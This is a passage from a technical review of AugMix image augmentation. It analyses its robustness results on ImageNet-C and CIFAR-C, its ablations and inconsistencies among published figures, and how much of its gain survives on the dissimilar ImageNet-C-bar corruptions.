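The original explanation for mixing is that it adds variety while keeping the image recognisable. Modas and colleagues found the more specific benefit that some mixed images look like the corrupted images in the test.

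Averaging an image with a shifted and slanted copy of itself creates an effect that resembles defocus or motion blur. On the small CIFAR-10 images, averaging the original with a solarized copy creates scattered bright and dark pixels, much like impulse noise. AugMix has no blur or noise operations, and none of its operations produces these effects alone.

The researchers measured the resemblance on 1,000 ImageNet training images. For each image, they made 75 corrupted versions (15 corruptions at five severities) and 100 AugMix copies. A separate network, trained without labels, converted every image into a list of features. For each corrupted version, they then found the AugMix copy with the closest features, measured by cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of features point in the same direction.

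The average distance from the unaltered image to its corrupted versions was 0.0254. For the closest copy, it was 0.0206 with unmixed chains and 0.0175 with mixing, so mixing accounts for about 40% of the total reduction. The medians fell in the same order, from 0.0064 to 0.0036 to 0.0026.

This fits the ImageNet results reasonably well. AugMix improves most over Random AutoAugment* on contrast, motion blur and zoom blur. Overlaid, misaligned copies explain the gains on the blurs, and averaging an image with a partly inverted version can lower its contrast. The distances are only correlated with robustness, since the experiment didn't train any networks on images chosen for their distance. They also raise a question of fairness, because a method that happens to imitate the test corruptions may do less well on others.

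### How much variety is enough

AugMix draws a new alteration for every copy, and the AugMix paper argues that this stops the network from memorising a fixed set of alterations. Mintun and colleagues tested how many different alterations the network needs.

They first drew 100,000 complete AugMix alterations. Then they trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with random draws from a small fixed subset of these, without the consistency loss. Normal training would have produced about 5 million different alterations, one for each of the 50,000 images in each of 100 passes. A random subset of only about 1,000 gave the same error on corrupted images as unlimited sampling. (The caption of the chart names ImageNet-C, but the text and the number of training images both point to CIFAR-10-C.)

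With a list of 1,000 alterations, the network trains on each one about 5,000 times, applied to different images. This gives it ample opportunity to memorise the alterations, but the repetition did no measurable harm. The network still rarely gets the same finished picture twice, because each photograph receives about 95 different alterations over 100 passes.

The network needs far more variety than the eight distortions that failed to protect against a ninth in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. But beyond about a thousand random draws, adding more doesn't measurably improve results on CIFAR-10-C.

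Which alterations are in the set matters more than how many there are. Mintun and colleagues also ranked the 100,000 alterations by how closely they resembled the test corruptions, again using a network's features. About 100 of the most similar ones were enough to beat ordinary AugMix. Using the least similar ones raised the error by around five points.

Training on the best subset gained only about one point, even though the network saw helpful alterations all the time. Ordinary AugMix uses them only occasionally, and this is apparently almost enough. Useless alterations therefore do little harm, which is why a broad random scheme can work without any search. Choosing the alterations closest to the test corruptions requires knowing those corruptions in advance, so this is useful for studying the method but is not a fair way to train.

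### Settings that hardly matter, and some that might

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix's settings on ImageNet. They started with a network trained for 90 epochs, using three chains of one to three operations each, a loss computed on each original image and two augmented copies, and $\alpha = 0.5$. When they changed the settings, they found that the mCE "does not change substantially".

The choice of $\alpha = 0.5$ is a little surprising, because the paper's pseudocode uses 1. At 0.5 the mixtures are more uneven, and about 20% of copies are more than 90% original, compared with 10% at $\alpha = 1$. If this makes little difference, the exact distribution of the weights can't be very important. MosaicML also found that three chains of random length and $\alpha = 1$ worked well for several ResNet-family networks.

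Small differences between settings would have been hard to detect. When Mintun and colleagues ran AugMix five times on ImageNet, the average error had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or roughly 0.9 points of mCE. A single run per setting can therefore rule out a large effect but not identify the best value.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that two augmented copies in the JSD work better than one, and that a third adds little. Going from one copy to two raises the network's computation by half, since it processes three images per photograph instead of two. Adding another copy would raise it by a further 33% for almost no benefit. The paper's text gives no figures for this comparison, so a user who needs to save time can't weigh the lost robustness against the time saved.

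The strength of the loss, $\lambda$, has been studied less. The nearest evidence comes from AugMax, by Wang and colleagues, which keeps the same loss but replaces one of the two copies with a deliberately difficult mixture. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet reached 88.9% accuracy at $\lambda = 1$, 90.7% at 10 and 90.3% at 15. This suggests a broad optimum near AugMix's usual value of 12. But $\lambda = 1$ worked better for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so the best value probably depends on the network and the dataset.

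Wang and colleagues also tested whether originals and copies should have separate batch normalisation statistics, the option that timm offers. For AugMix with a Wide ResNet 40-2, this made almost no difference beyond the variation between runs. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 89.0% with shared statistics and 89.1% with separate ones, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 64.6% with shared statistics and 64.1% with separate ones. Replacing half of each normalisation layer with instance normalisation, which uses the statistics of each image alone, and keeping separate batch statistics for the rest raised accuracy slightly, to 89.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 65.0% on CIFAR-100-C.

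### Adding Mixup to AugMix

Combining AugMix with Mixup gave an error of 13.3% on CIFAR-10-C, far better than Mixup alone (22.3%) but slightly worse than even AugMix without its consistency loss (13.1%).

Two later experiments show that mixing different images doesn't always harm AugMix. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) introduces a form of Mixup that combines the most important regions of two images and takes account of local detail. Applying it to pairs of AugMix images and dropping the JSD loss reduced the error on CIFAR-100-C from 32.2% to 29.9%, and the clean error from 20.5% to 16.5%. The CIFAR-100-C figures cover 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning, so they aren't comparable with the 15-corruption results above.

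Erichson and colleagues combined AugMix with Manifold Mixup, which averages two images' pixels and also their features inside the network. They kept the consistency loss, and the error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 33.1% to 30.7%.

The failure in the original paper may therefore come from the way it combined the two methods. Plain Mixup lays one whole picture over another, and AugMix then adds several displaced outlines of both. Puzzle Mix is designed to keep the important part of each picture visible. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the three experiments also differed in network, dataset and training settings.

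### What the comparison without the loss leaves open

In the ablation, adding the consistency loss improves results by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but it also changes which images are labelled and how many the network processes. Without the loss, the network usually trains on one labelled altered copy of each photograph. When the loss is added, the network uses the label with the original photograph instead and processes three times as many images per step.

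A cleaner test would give the network the original and both copies in two runs, one attaching the label to all three and the other using the consistency loss. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with other operations and a different penalty, and consistency gave one to two points more accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Agreement itself therefore probably helps in AugMix too, but their result doesn't show how much it would help on corrupted images.

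Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues trained their three Wide ResNets for 200 passes through the data, twice as many as in the original ablation. The networks' errors were only 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C. If doubling the training of full AugMix helps so little, tripling the images is unlikely to account for 3.9 points. The comparison is loose because the results come from two laboratories, and a network without the consistency loss might benefit more from longer training.

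Measured training times also make an equal budget harder to define. On one graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 2,669 seconds for an ordinary pass through ImageNet with ResNet-18 and 3,622 with AugMix, an increase of 36%. Modas and colleagues measured an increase of 20% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both figures are far below the threefold increase in network computation, probably because loading the images took much of the time in ordinary training. On such a system, a run without the loss could complete only about a fifth to a third more passes in the same time, and would have little chance of catching up. On a system limited by the graphics card, it could complete up to three times as many.

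*Puzzle Mix* used no consistency loss and needed two network evaluations per photograph instead of AugMix's three, but it had a lower error. The loss improves AugMix in every direct comparison above, but at least one other way of using the same images gave more robustness with less computation.

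## Results on ImageNet-C and related tests

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks, using a standard large-batch training recipe. They trained the AutoAugment* and AugMix models for 180 epochs.

Two of the baselines, AutoAugment* and Random AutoAugment*, use operations like AugMix's without mixing. The other three work differently:

- Patch Uniform fills a random region of each training image with uniform noise. The original method uses Gaussian noise, which the researchers replaced because it is one of the test corruptions. They tried 30 settings to find the best one.
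- MaxBlur pooling changes the network instead of the images. It smooths the output of the pooling layers, which reduce the resolution inside the network. This was the only method for which the researchers used existing trained models.
- Stylized ImageNet (SIN) adds copies of the training images repainted in other visual styles.

| Training method | Clean error (%) | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
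| Random AutoAugment* | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0 | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AutoAugment* | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix lowers the mCE by 12.2 points, compared with 7.9 for AutoAugment*, the best of the other methods. AugMix also has the lowest clean error in the table. Adding Stylized ImageNet lowers the mCE by another 3.5 points, but the network then makes more errors on clean images than a network with standard training.

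Measured by ordinary error rate, the standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 64% of corrupted images, and the one trained with AugMix misclassifies about 54%. The 64% in the paper's introduction probably comes from this standard network, although its clean error is 23.9%, not the 22% given there.

### Gains by corruption

The next table sorts the 15 corruptions by how much AugMix reduces the corruption error. The last column gives the best score among the other five methods, leaving out the combination with Stylized ImageNet.

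| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | Reduction | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 21 | 68 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 18 | 76 |
| Impulse noise | 82 | 67 | 15 | 70 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 65 | 14 | 67 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 66 | 14 | 68 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 66 | 14 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 70 | 12 | 74 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 79 | 12 | 80 |
| Snow | 86 | 75 | 11 | 74 |
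| JPEG compression | 80 | 69 | 11 | 71 |
| Frosted glass blur | 90 | 80 | 10 | 83 |
| Frost | 81 | 72 | 9 | 72 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 8 | 63 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 69 | 8 | 57 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 | 7 | 56 |

AugMix improves on standard training for every corruption. It has the best score on 10 of the 15 and ties with MaxBlur pooling on frost. Its lead over the other methods is largest on zoom blur, contrast and motion blur, and overlaid copies of an image can resemble these corruptions. It also beats Patch Uniform by two to three points on the three noise corruptions, even though Patch Uniform trains on noise.

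AugMix's gain on brightness is small partly because there was little room to improve. It lowers the ordinary error rate on brightness from about 37% to 33%, and neither network can be expected to do better there than on clean images. On contrast, the error rate falls from about 67% to 49%. Pixelation is a clearer weakness, because AutoAugment* beats AugMix by 12 points.

Combining Stylized ImageNet with AugMix lowers the corruption error on pixelation and snow by nine points each, but raises it on zoom blur from 66 to 72.

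### Stability between frames

On ImageNet-P, which uses short sequences of slightly changing frames, AugMix lowers the flip rate most on motion blur (from 62 to 30) and snow (from 66 to 38). Its gains on noise are smaller, and Patch Uniform does much better there, with a flip rate of 25 on shot noise compared with 41 for AugMix.

ImageNet-P is a less strict test of unseen changes than ImageNet-C, because its ten kinds of change include shifts and rotations, and AugMix trains on both. The results suggest that this overlap explains little of the improvement. AugMix lowers the flip rate by an average of about 20 points for the six changes in noise, blur, snow and brightness, and about 19 points for the four that move, turn, tilt or resize the image. AutoAugment* also trains on shifts, but it lowers the flip rate on them only from 43 to 40, while AugMix lowers it to 25.

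CIFAR-10-P is the equivalent test for CIFAR-10. With AugMix, the chance that a prediction changes between frames falls from 4.3% to 1.6%, averaged over four networks. Adversarial training reaches 2.2%, but its clean error is 17.3%, compared with 5.1% for AugMix.

### Results on CIFAR-C

For the CIFAR tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks: an All Convolutional Network, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt. The DenseNet and the ResNeXt needed 200 passes through the data, and the other two needed 100. They used the same AugMix settings throughout. The table gives the average error over the four networks.

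| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| AutoAugment* | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

Cutout, which hides part of each training image, and CutMix, which replaces part of each image with a piece of another, improve accuracy on clean images. But they do slightly worse than standard training on CIFAR-10-C, so clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness here.

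The training method also mattered more than the choice of network. On CIFAR-10-C, the highest error with AugMix was 15.0%, from the All Convolutional Network, while the lowest error with any other method was 22.3%, from a Wide ResNet trained with Mixup. The corresponding errors on CIFAR-100-C were 42.7% and 49.6%.

An independent implementation on GitHub, *Pytorch Implementation of AugMix (ICLR2020)*, reproduces the CIFAR-100-C result, with an error of 35.97%, almost exactly the 35.9% published for the Wide ResNet. Its documentation also reports an error of 39.7% without the consistency loss. Comparing the original with one augmented copy lowered the error by only 0.2 percentage points, to 39.5%, while using two or three copies lowered it to 36.0%.

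AugMix is much more effective on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Corruption raises the average error of standard CIFAR-10 networks by 23.6 percentage points, but AugMix reduces this increase by about two thirds, to 7.4 points. On ImageNet, AugMix reduces the increase by only a fifth, from about 40 points to about 32. The experiments don't show why, but it may be because overlaid, shifted copies resemble blur more closely in small images.

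AugMix also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, lowering the average calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5%.

### Sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns

The choice of the 15 corruptions is somewhat arbitrary, so Hendrycks and colleagues ran a more systematic test on CIFAR-10 based on Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually from light to dark across the image, while high-frequency waves alternate between light and dark every pixel or two.

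If $U_{i,j}$ is the wave pattern with frequency $i$ in one direction and $j$ in the other, the test changes every image $x$ to

$$x' = x + v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the wave. The researchers added one wave to the entire test set, recorded the network's error rate, and repeated this for all 32 × 32 waves. They plotted the results as a heat map, with low frequencies in the centre.

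A Wide ResNet with standard training was robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%, so a faint pattern of fine stripes made the network little better than random guessing. A network trained with Cutout had the same weakness. The network trained with AugMix was also robust at low frequencies, and it made far fewer errors at middle and high ones.

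These findings fit the large gains on noise, which contains a lot of high-frequency detail. Some methods improve accuracy on noise but lower it on other corruptions, whereas AugMix improves accuracy on Gaussian noise, fog and contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training Inception v3, another ImageNet network, on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on that noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%.

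### Why published mCE figures differ

Two sets of ImageNet-C figures for AugMix have been published. The GitHub page for the released code lists an mCE of 65.3 and an accuracy of 77.53% for a ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) also reports an mCE of 65.3, compared with 76.7 for a standard network.

| | Original paper | Released model and later papers |
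|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, mCE | 80.6 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, mCE | 68.4 | 65.3 |
| Reduction | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Standard clean error (%) | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| AugMix clean error (%) | 22.4 | 22.5 |

AugMix lowers the mCE by about 15% within each set, from 80.6 to 68.4 in one and from 76.7 to 65.3 in the other. Comparing across sets would overstate the reduction as 15.3 points (80.6 to 65.3) or understate it as 8.3 (76.7 to 68.4).

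The leaderboard kept by Hendrycks and Dietterich mixes results from the older and newer sets. It lists AugMix at 65.3 and the baseline at 76.7, but Patch Uniform's 74.3 comes from the older set. Patch Uniform therefore seems to gain only 2.4 points, although its actual gain was 6.3. A note below the table warns about this.

One possible cause of the discrepancy is how the researchers loaded the test images. ImageNet-C is available as JPEG files, which contain compression damage on top of the corruption itself. Applying the corruptions in memory, just before the network processes each image, avoids the extra compression.

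Accuracy can be very different when corruptions are applied in memory than when the corrupted images are loaded from JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise recognised 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise applied in memory, but only 10% with the JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. An ordinary Inception v3 averaged about 36% accuracy on six noises and blurs in memory and 31% with the files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore lists the two versions of each corruption separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend the JPEG files, so that everyone tests on the same images.

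This effect works in the wrong direction to explain the higher figure. Images corrupted in memory are easier, so testing on them should have lowered the baseline's mCE below 76.7, assuming the researchers still divided by AlexNet's published errors. The effect also seems too small for ResNet-50, since the two baselines differ by about three points. Mintun and colleagues tested two models from *The Many Faces of Robustness* on images corrupted in memory and found average errors of 46.6% and 41.0%. Converting the corruption errors reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives about 47.3% and 41.9%. If those errors came from the JPEG files, as the benchmark's makers recommend, in-memory testing lowered the error by less than one point.

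Different training code is a more likely cause. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues mention that a ResNet-50 trained "with a different codebase" scored 80.6, the same as the baseline in the AugMix paper. The GitHub page describes its training programs as PyTorch re-implementations, so the released model didn't come from the original code either.

The results on individual corruptions fit this explanation. The older baseline is one or two points better on the three noise corruptions, but eight or nine points worse on snow, fog, brightness and contrast. A change in JPEG compression would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The cause is unconfirmed, however, because the AugMix paper doesn't specify how the test images were loaded, and neither paper identifies which code difference mattered.

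The original paper also has two smaller inconsistencies. Its text gives an mCE of 64.1 for AugMix with Stylized ImageNet, but its table gives 64.9, which matches the average of the 15 corruption errors in that row. Its introduction says error falls from 28.4% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 54.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The results table instead lists drops from 29.0% to 12.5% and from 55.6% to 38.3%, which match the averages of its rows.

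Mintun and colleagues independently checked the overall gain. They trained five networks with standard augmentation and five with AugMix, and tested them all on ImageNet-C corruptions applied in memory. The average error was 58.1% with standard augmentation and 49.2% with AugMix, a reduction of 8.9 points. The reduction was about 9.9 points in the original paper and 9.3 for the released model.

### AugMix with DeepAugment

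AugMix gives its best ImageNet-C results when combined with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks. The next table groups the corruption errors that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report for ResNet-50 and gives each group's average.

| Training method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
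| Standard | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 23.9 |
| AugMix | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 22.5 |
| DeepAugment | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 23.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 24.2 |

DeepAugment alone beats AugMix, mainly because it does much better on noise. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment helps little on noise, but it lowers the corruption error on blurs by 12 points. The combined network lacks the improvement in clean accuracy that AugMix gives by itself.

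On ResNeXt-101, a larger network, the combination lowered the mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. The same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images scored 51.7, so better augmentation of ImageNet reduced errors on corrupted images more than pretraining on roughly a thousand times as much labelled data did. The Instagram network was more accurate on clean images, with an error of 17.8% compared with 20.1% for the network trained with the combination.

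### Where the figures stand now

AugMix alone no longer holds the record on ImageNet-C, even among ResNet-50 networks. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard, last updated in August 2022, DeepAugment with AugMix is first with a mean corruption error of 53.6. Assemble-ResNet50, which combines several changes to the network and its training, is second at 56.5 but has a much lower clean error of 17.9%. ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be difficult for the network, scores 63.

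AugMix's result is still fairly competitive among single augmentation methods. OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c* lists it at 65.3 (lower is better), close behind APR-SP, a 2021 method, at 65.0. APR-SP with DeepAugment scores 57.5, worse than AugMix with DeepAugment. AugMix is also still first on Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-P leaderboard, which has only three entries.

Newer networks have overtaken AugMix more clearly. By 2021, Mintun and colleagues had measured an average ImageNet-C error of 44.4% for ResNeSt-50d, a redesigned ResNet, and 44.5% for a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. AugMix had an error of 49.2% in the same tests. Neither of the newer models relied mainly on augmentation for its robustness.

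*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports 78.7% accuracy for ViT-H/14, a very large transformer. That is an error of about 21%, compared with about 52% for the released AugMix model. The comparison is rough because the transformer's average covers 19 corruptions instead of 15, but four extra corruptions can't account for a 30-point gap. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since ViT-L/16, another large transformer in the study, had only 49.3% accuracy, while the smaller ViT-B/16 reached 67.7%.

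Some methods adapt the network during the test, which makes the task easier. For example, they can recompute the batch normalisation statistics from the corrupted images. According to HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C*, this lowers the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 to 62.2, or to 65.0 when only eight test images are used at a time. An ordinary network can thus match AugMix without special training, but it needs several images with the same kind of corruption together, which AugMix does not. The two approaches also work together, since DeepAugment with AugMix reaches an mCE of 48.4 when it adapts to eight images.

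Researchers increasingly use these test sets to study other questions. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) uses CIFAR-C and mCE to test whether shrinking a network makes it less robust. *SwordBench* (2026), which examines ways of steering a network's internal representation of images, includes ImageNet-C tests on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The study used only Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4 because only these consistently lowered accuracy across the networks tested. It left out severity 5 because the corruption often hid the object completely.

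## Keeping the test corruptions out of training

AugMix's results on ImageNet-C are evidence about unforeseen damage only if the network hasn't trained on the test corruptions. Li and colleagues measured how much such training can help, using a large vision transformer and LAION-C, their proposed successor to ImageNet-C. Averaged over six distortions, the network recognised about 57% of the test images before further training on other images with the same distortions, and about 88% afterwards.

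Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the network to encounter the ImageNet-C corruptions only at test time, so they left five of AutoAugment's operations out of AugMix: contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout. They also used no operation that adds noise or blur.

### What the rule removes

Of the five excluded operations, only contrast and brightness share their names with any of the 15 test corruptions. The other three are less closely related to the test. Reducing an image's sharpness blurs it. Reducing its colour makes it greyer, which resembles the saturation corruption in the benchmark's extra set for tuning. Cutout blanks out a square, which no test corruption does, although snow and frost also hide parts of the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the five operations "may overlap" with the test, so they were already excluding operations that resembled a test corruption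 as well as those that matched one.

They applied the same rule to the baselines AutoAugment* and Patch Uniform. The restriction seems to have hurt AutoAugment, at least. Mintun and colleagues, who kept the overlapping operations for their analysis, trained the same Wide ResNet with AutoAugment and reached an error of 19.4% on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment* reached only 23.9%, although the two groups' standard networks had almost identical errors of 27.0% and 26.9%. Without the overlapping operations, AutoAugment therefore lost more than half of its gain. Some of the loss may have another cause, because AutoAugment's search chose operations that work well in pairs, and removing one breaks up the pair.

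The ImageNet results don't follow this pattern. AutoAugment removed about 5% of the errors in the tests by Mintun and colleagues, while AutoAugment* lowered the mCE by about 10% in the AugMix paper. Longer training in the AugMix paper may explain the reversal.

### Autocontrast, equalize and solarize

If resemblance is a reason to exclude an operation, some of the nine that remain are also questionable. Autocontrast is the clearest case, though equalize also changes contrast. If a hazy photograph has pixel values from 60 to 180, autocontrast stretches them to run from 0 to 255, so the original has less than half the contrast of the altered version. The consistency loss rewards the network for giving both versions the same answer. The contrast corruption in ImageNet-C works in the opposite direction, making ordinary photographs duller, but a network trained to ignore one difference has been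 partly trained to ignore the other.

Solarize can reduce contrast once AugMix mixes its output with the original. In a copy that is half original and half solarized, a bright pixel with value $v$ becomes

$$0.5\,v + 0.5\,(255 - v) = 127.5$$

whatever $v$ was, as long as it was above the threshold. All the shading in a white cloud would turn into one flat grey.

Contrast was also the corruption on which AugMix improved most on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report a network trained without autocontrast, equalize and solarize, so it's unclear from their results how much of that improvement depends on these operations. None of the training operations shares a name with a test corruption, but some clearly change an image in similar ways.

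### Motion blur without training on blur

Mintun and colleagues studied this problem systematically, starting with a toy experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each of several simple operations, such as shifts or rotations. Each training image was an overlay of random versions of that one operation, in the manner of AugMix. They then tested every network on motion blur, which none of these operations contains.

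The networks trained on shifting, shearing or rotating did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained on posterize, equalize or solarize showed no gain. Overlaid shifts look like blur, and this similarity apparently affects the network's performance. A researcher who checked only the names of the operations would have called motion blur unseen in all six cases.

### Minimal sample distance

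To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between image changes, not between images. They used a Wide ResNet trained with ordinary cropping and mirroring, and took the values in its last hidden layer as a description of an image. Let $\hat f(x)$ be this list of values for image $x$. A change $t$, such as a particular rotation or a particular pattern of noise, then has the description

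$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

which is how far $t$ moves an image's features, averaged over 100 training images. Two changes are similar if they move the features in a similar way, even when the pixels differ.

An augmentation scheme produces many different changes, and so does a corruption. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between a scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is

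$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

Here $A$ is a set of 100,000 augmentations drawn from the scheme, and the expectation is an average over 100 random versions of the corruption. The MSD is the distance from this average to the closest augmentation in $A$.

The distance between the two averages would be misleading, though it is the more obvious choice. For example, suppose the features have only two dimensions, with one corruption at (10, 0) and another at (0, 10). A broad scheme produces (9, 0) half the time and (0, 9) the other half. A narrow scheme always produces (6, 0).

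| Scheme | Average | Distance from average to (10, 0) | MSD to (10, 0) | MSD to (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (4.5, 4.5) | 7.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | (6, 0) | 4 | 4 | 11.7 |

The broad scheme's average is far from the first corruption, even though half of the scheme's images almost reproduce that corruption. The MSD captures this close match but doesn't reflect how often it occurs.

Ignoring frequency is reasonable if a network can learn from rare examples, and Mintun and colleagues tested whether it can. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

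### The 512 schemes

A scheme can include or leave out each of nine operations, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme, combining the operations in chains and overlays as AugMix does. For every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they compared each scheme's MSD with its network's error.

They measured the relation by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes have the same order by distance as by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The researchers suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that already varies a lot from image to image. Using a VGG network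 for the features lowered most of the correlations slightly, but the same three remained the lowest.

The gains from adding an operation were specific to the corruptions it resembled, which suggests that variety alone doesn't explain the correlation across these schemes. Adding solarize to a scheme greatly lowered its distance to impulse noise but had little effect on its distance to motion blur, and adding horizontal translation did the reverse. In both cases, error on the similar corruption tended to fall with the distance. Schemes with more operations have more chances of coming close to a corruption, and their greater variety might reduce error for other reasons, so a correlation could arise even if resemblance didn't matter. But variety alone would help about equally on all corruptions.

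Mintun and colleagues also took a trained network and used the augmented images only to recompute its batch normalisation statistics. The MSD still correlated well with the error, though less strongly than after full training. Some of the advantage of an augmentation that resembles the test corruptions may therefore come from shifting the network's internal averages towards those of corrupted images, without the network learning any new features.

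### Building a dissimilar test set

If AugMix does well on ImageNet-C because its images happen to resemble the test corruptions, it should do less well on corruptions of a different kind. Mintun and colleagues built a second test set to check this. They called it ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the final C, and selected its corruptions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. These include warps, blurs, colour distortions, noises and patterns that hide part of the image, each in ten strengths.
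2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets at random. Each had ten corruptions at five severities, and a network with standard training had to have almost the same average error on it as on ImageNet-C, within one percentage point.
3. For each corruption and severity in a candidate set, they calculated the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C, then averaged these distances over the set.
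4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to the distance on average, and kept the top ten.

Without the second step, the procedure might have picked the hardest corruptions instead of the most unfamiliar ones, because severe damage tends to be far from everything. The researchers used only networks with standard training to make the selection, and fixed it before looking at results for any augmentation method, so they didn't choose corruptions based on how difficult they were for AugMix.

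The final set contains blue noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, a checkerboard, concentric sine waves, waves of a single frequency, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which distorts the picture the way moving water bends light. CIFAR-10-C-bar was built in the same way but has some different corruptions, including ripples and a circular motion blur.

Both sets are far from the old benchmark, but the procedure did not measure their distance from AugMix, so some of the new corruptions could still resemble AugMix's images.

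### How much of the gain survives

The next table shows ResNet-50's average error on both ImageNet sets, with gains relative to standard training. Patch Gaussian is the original form of Patch Uniform and uses Gaussian noise in the patches.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
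| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix loses 3.6 points of its 8.9-point gain. This drop is too large to be chance, since the averages come from five runs and the largest standard deviation is 0.7. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rises from 11.1% to 16.0% while the baseline's stays at about 27%, so AugMix's gain shrinks from 15.9 points to 11.1.

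Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as a different design or much more training data. Three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, by two to three points, and the other two changed by about a point or less. Only the augmentation methods got worse as a group, so the new set isn't simply harder for every good network.

Patch Gaussian best illustrates how testing on ImageNet-C alone can hide differences between methods. Its error on ImageNet-C is within 0.1 points of AugMix's, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new corruptions.

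### Where the remaining gain comes from

An average over ten corruptions can conceal a lot, and in this case it does.

| ImageNet-C-bar corruption | Standard error (%) | AugMix error (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
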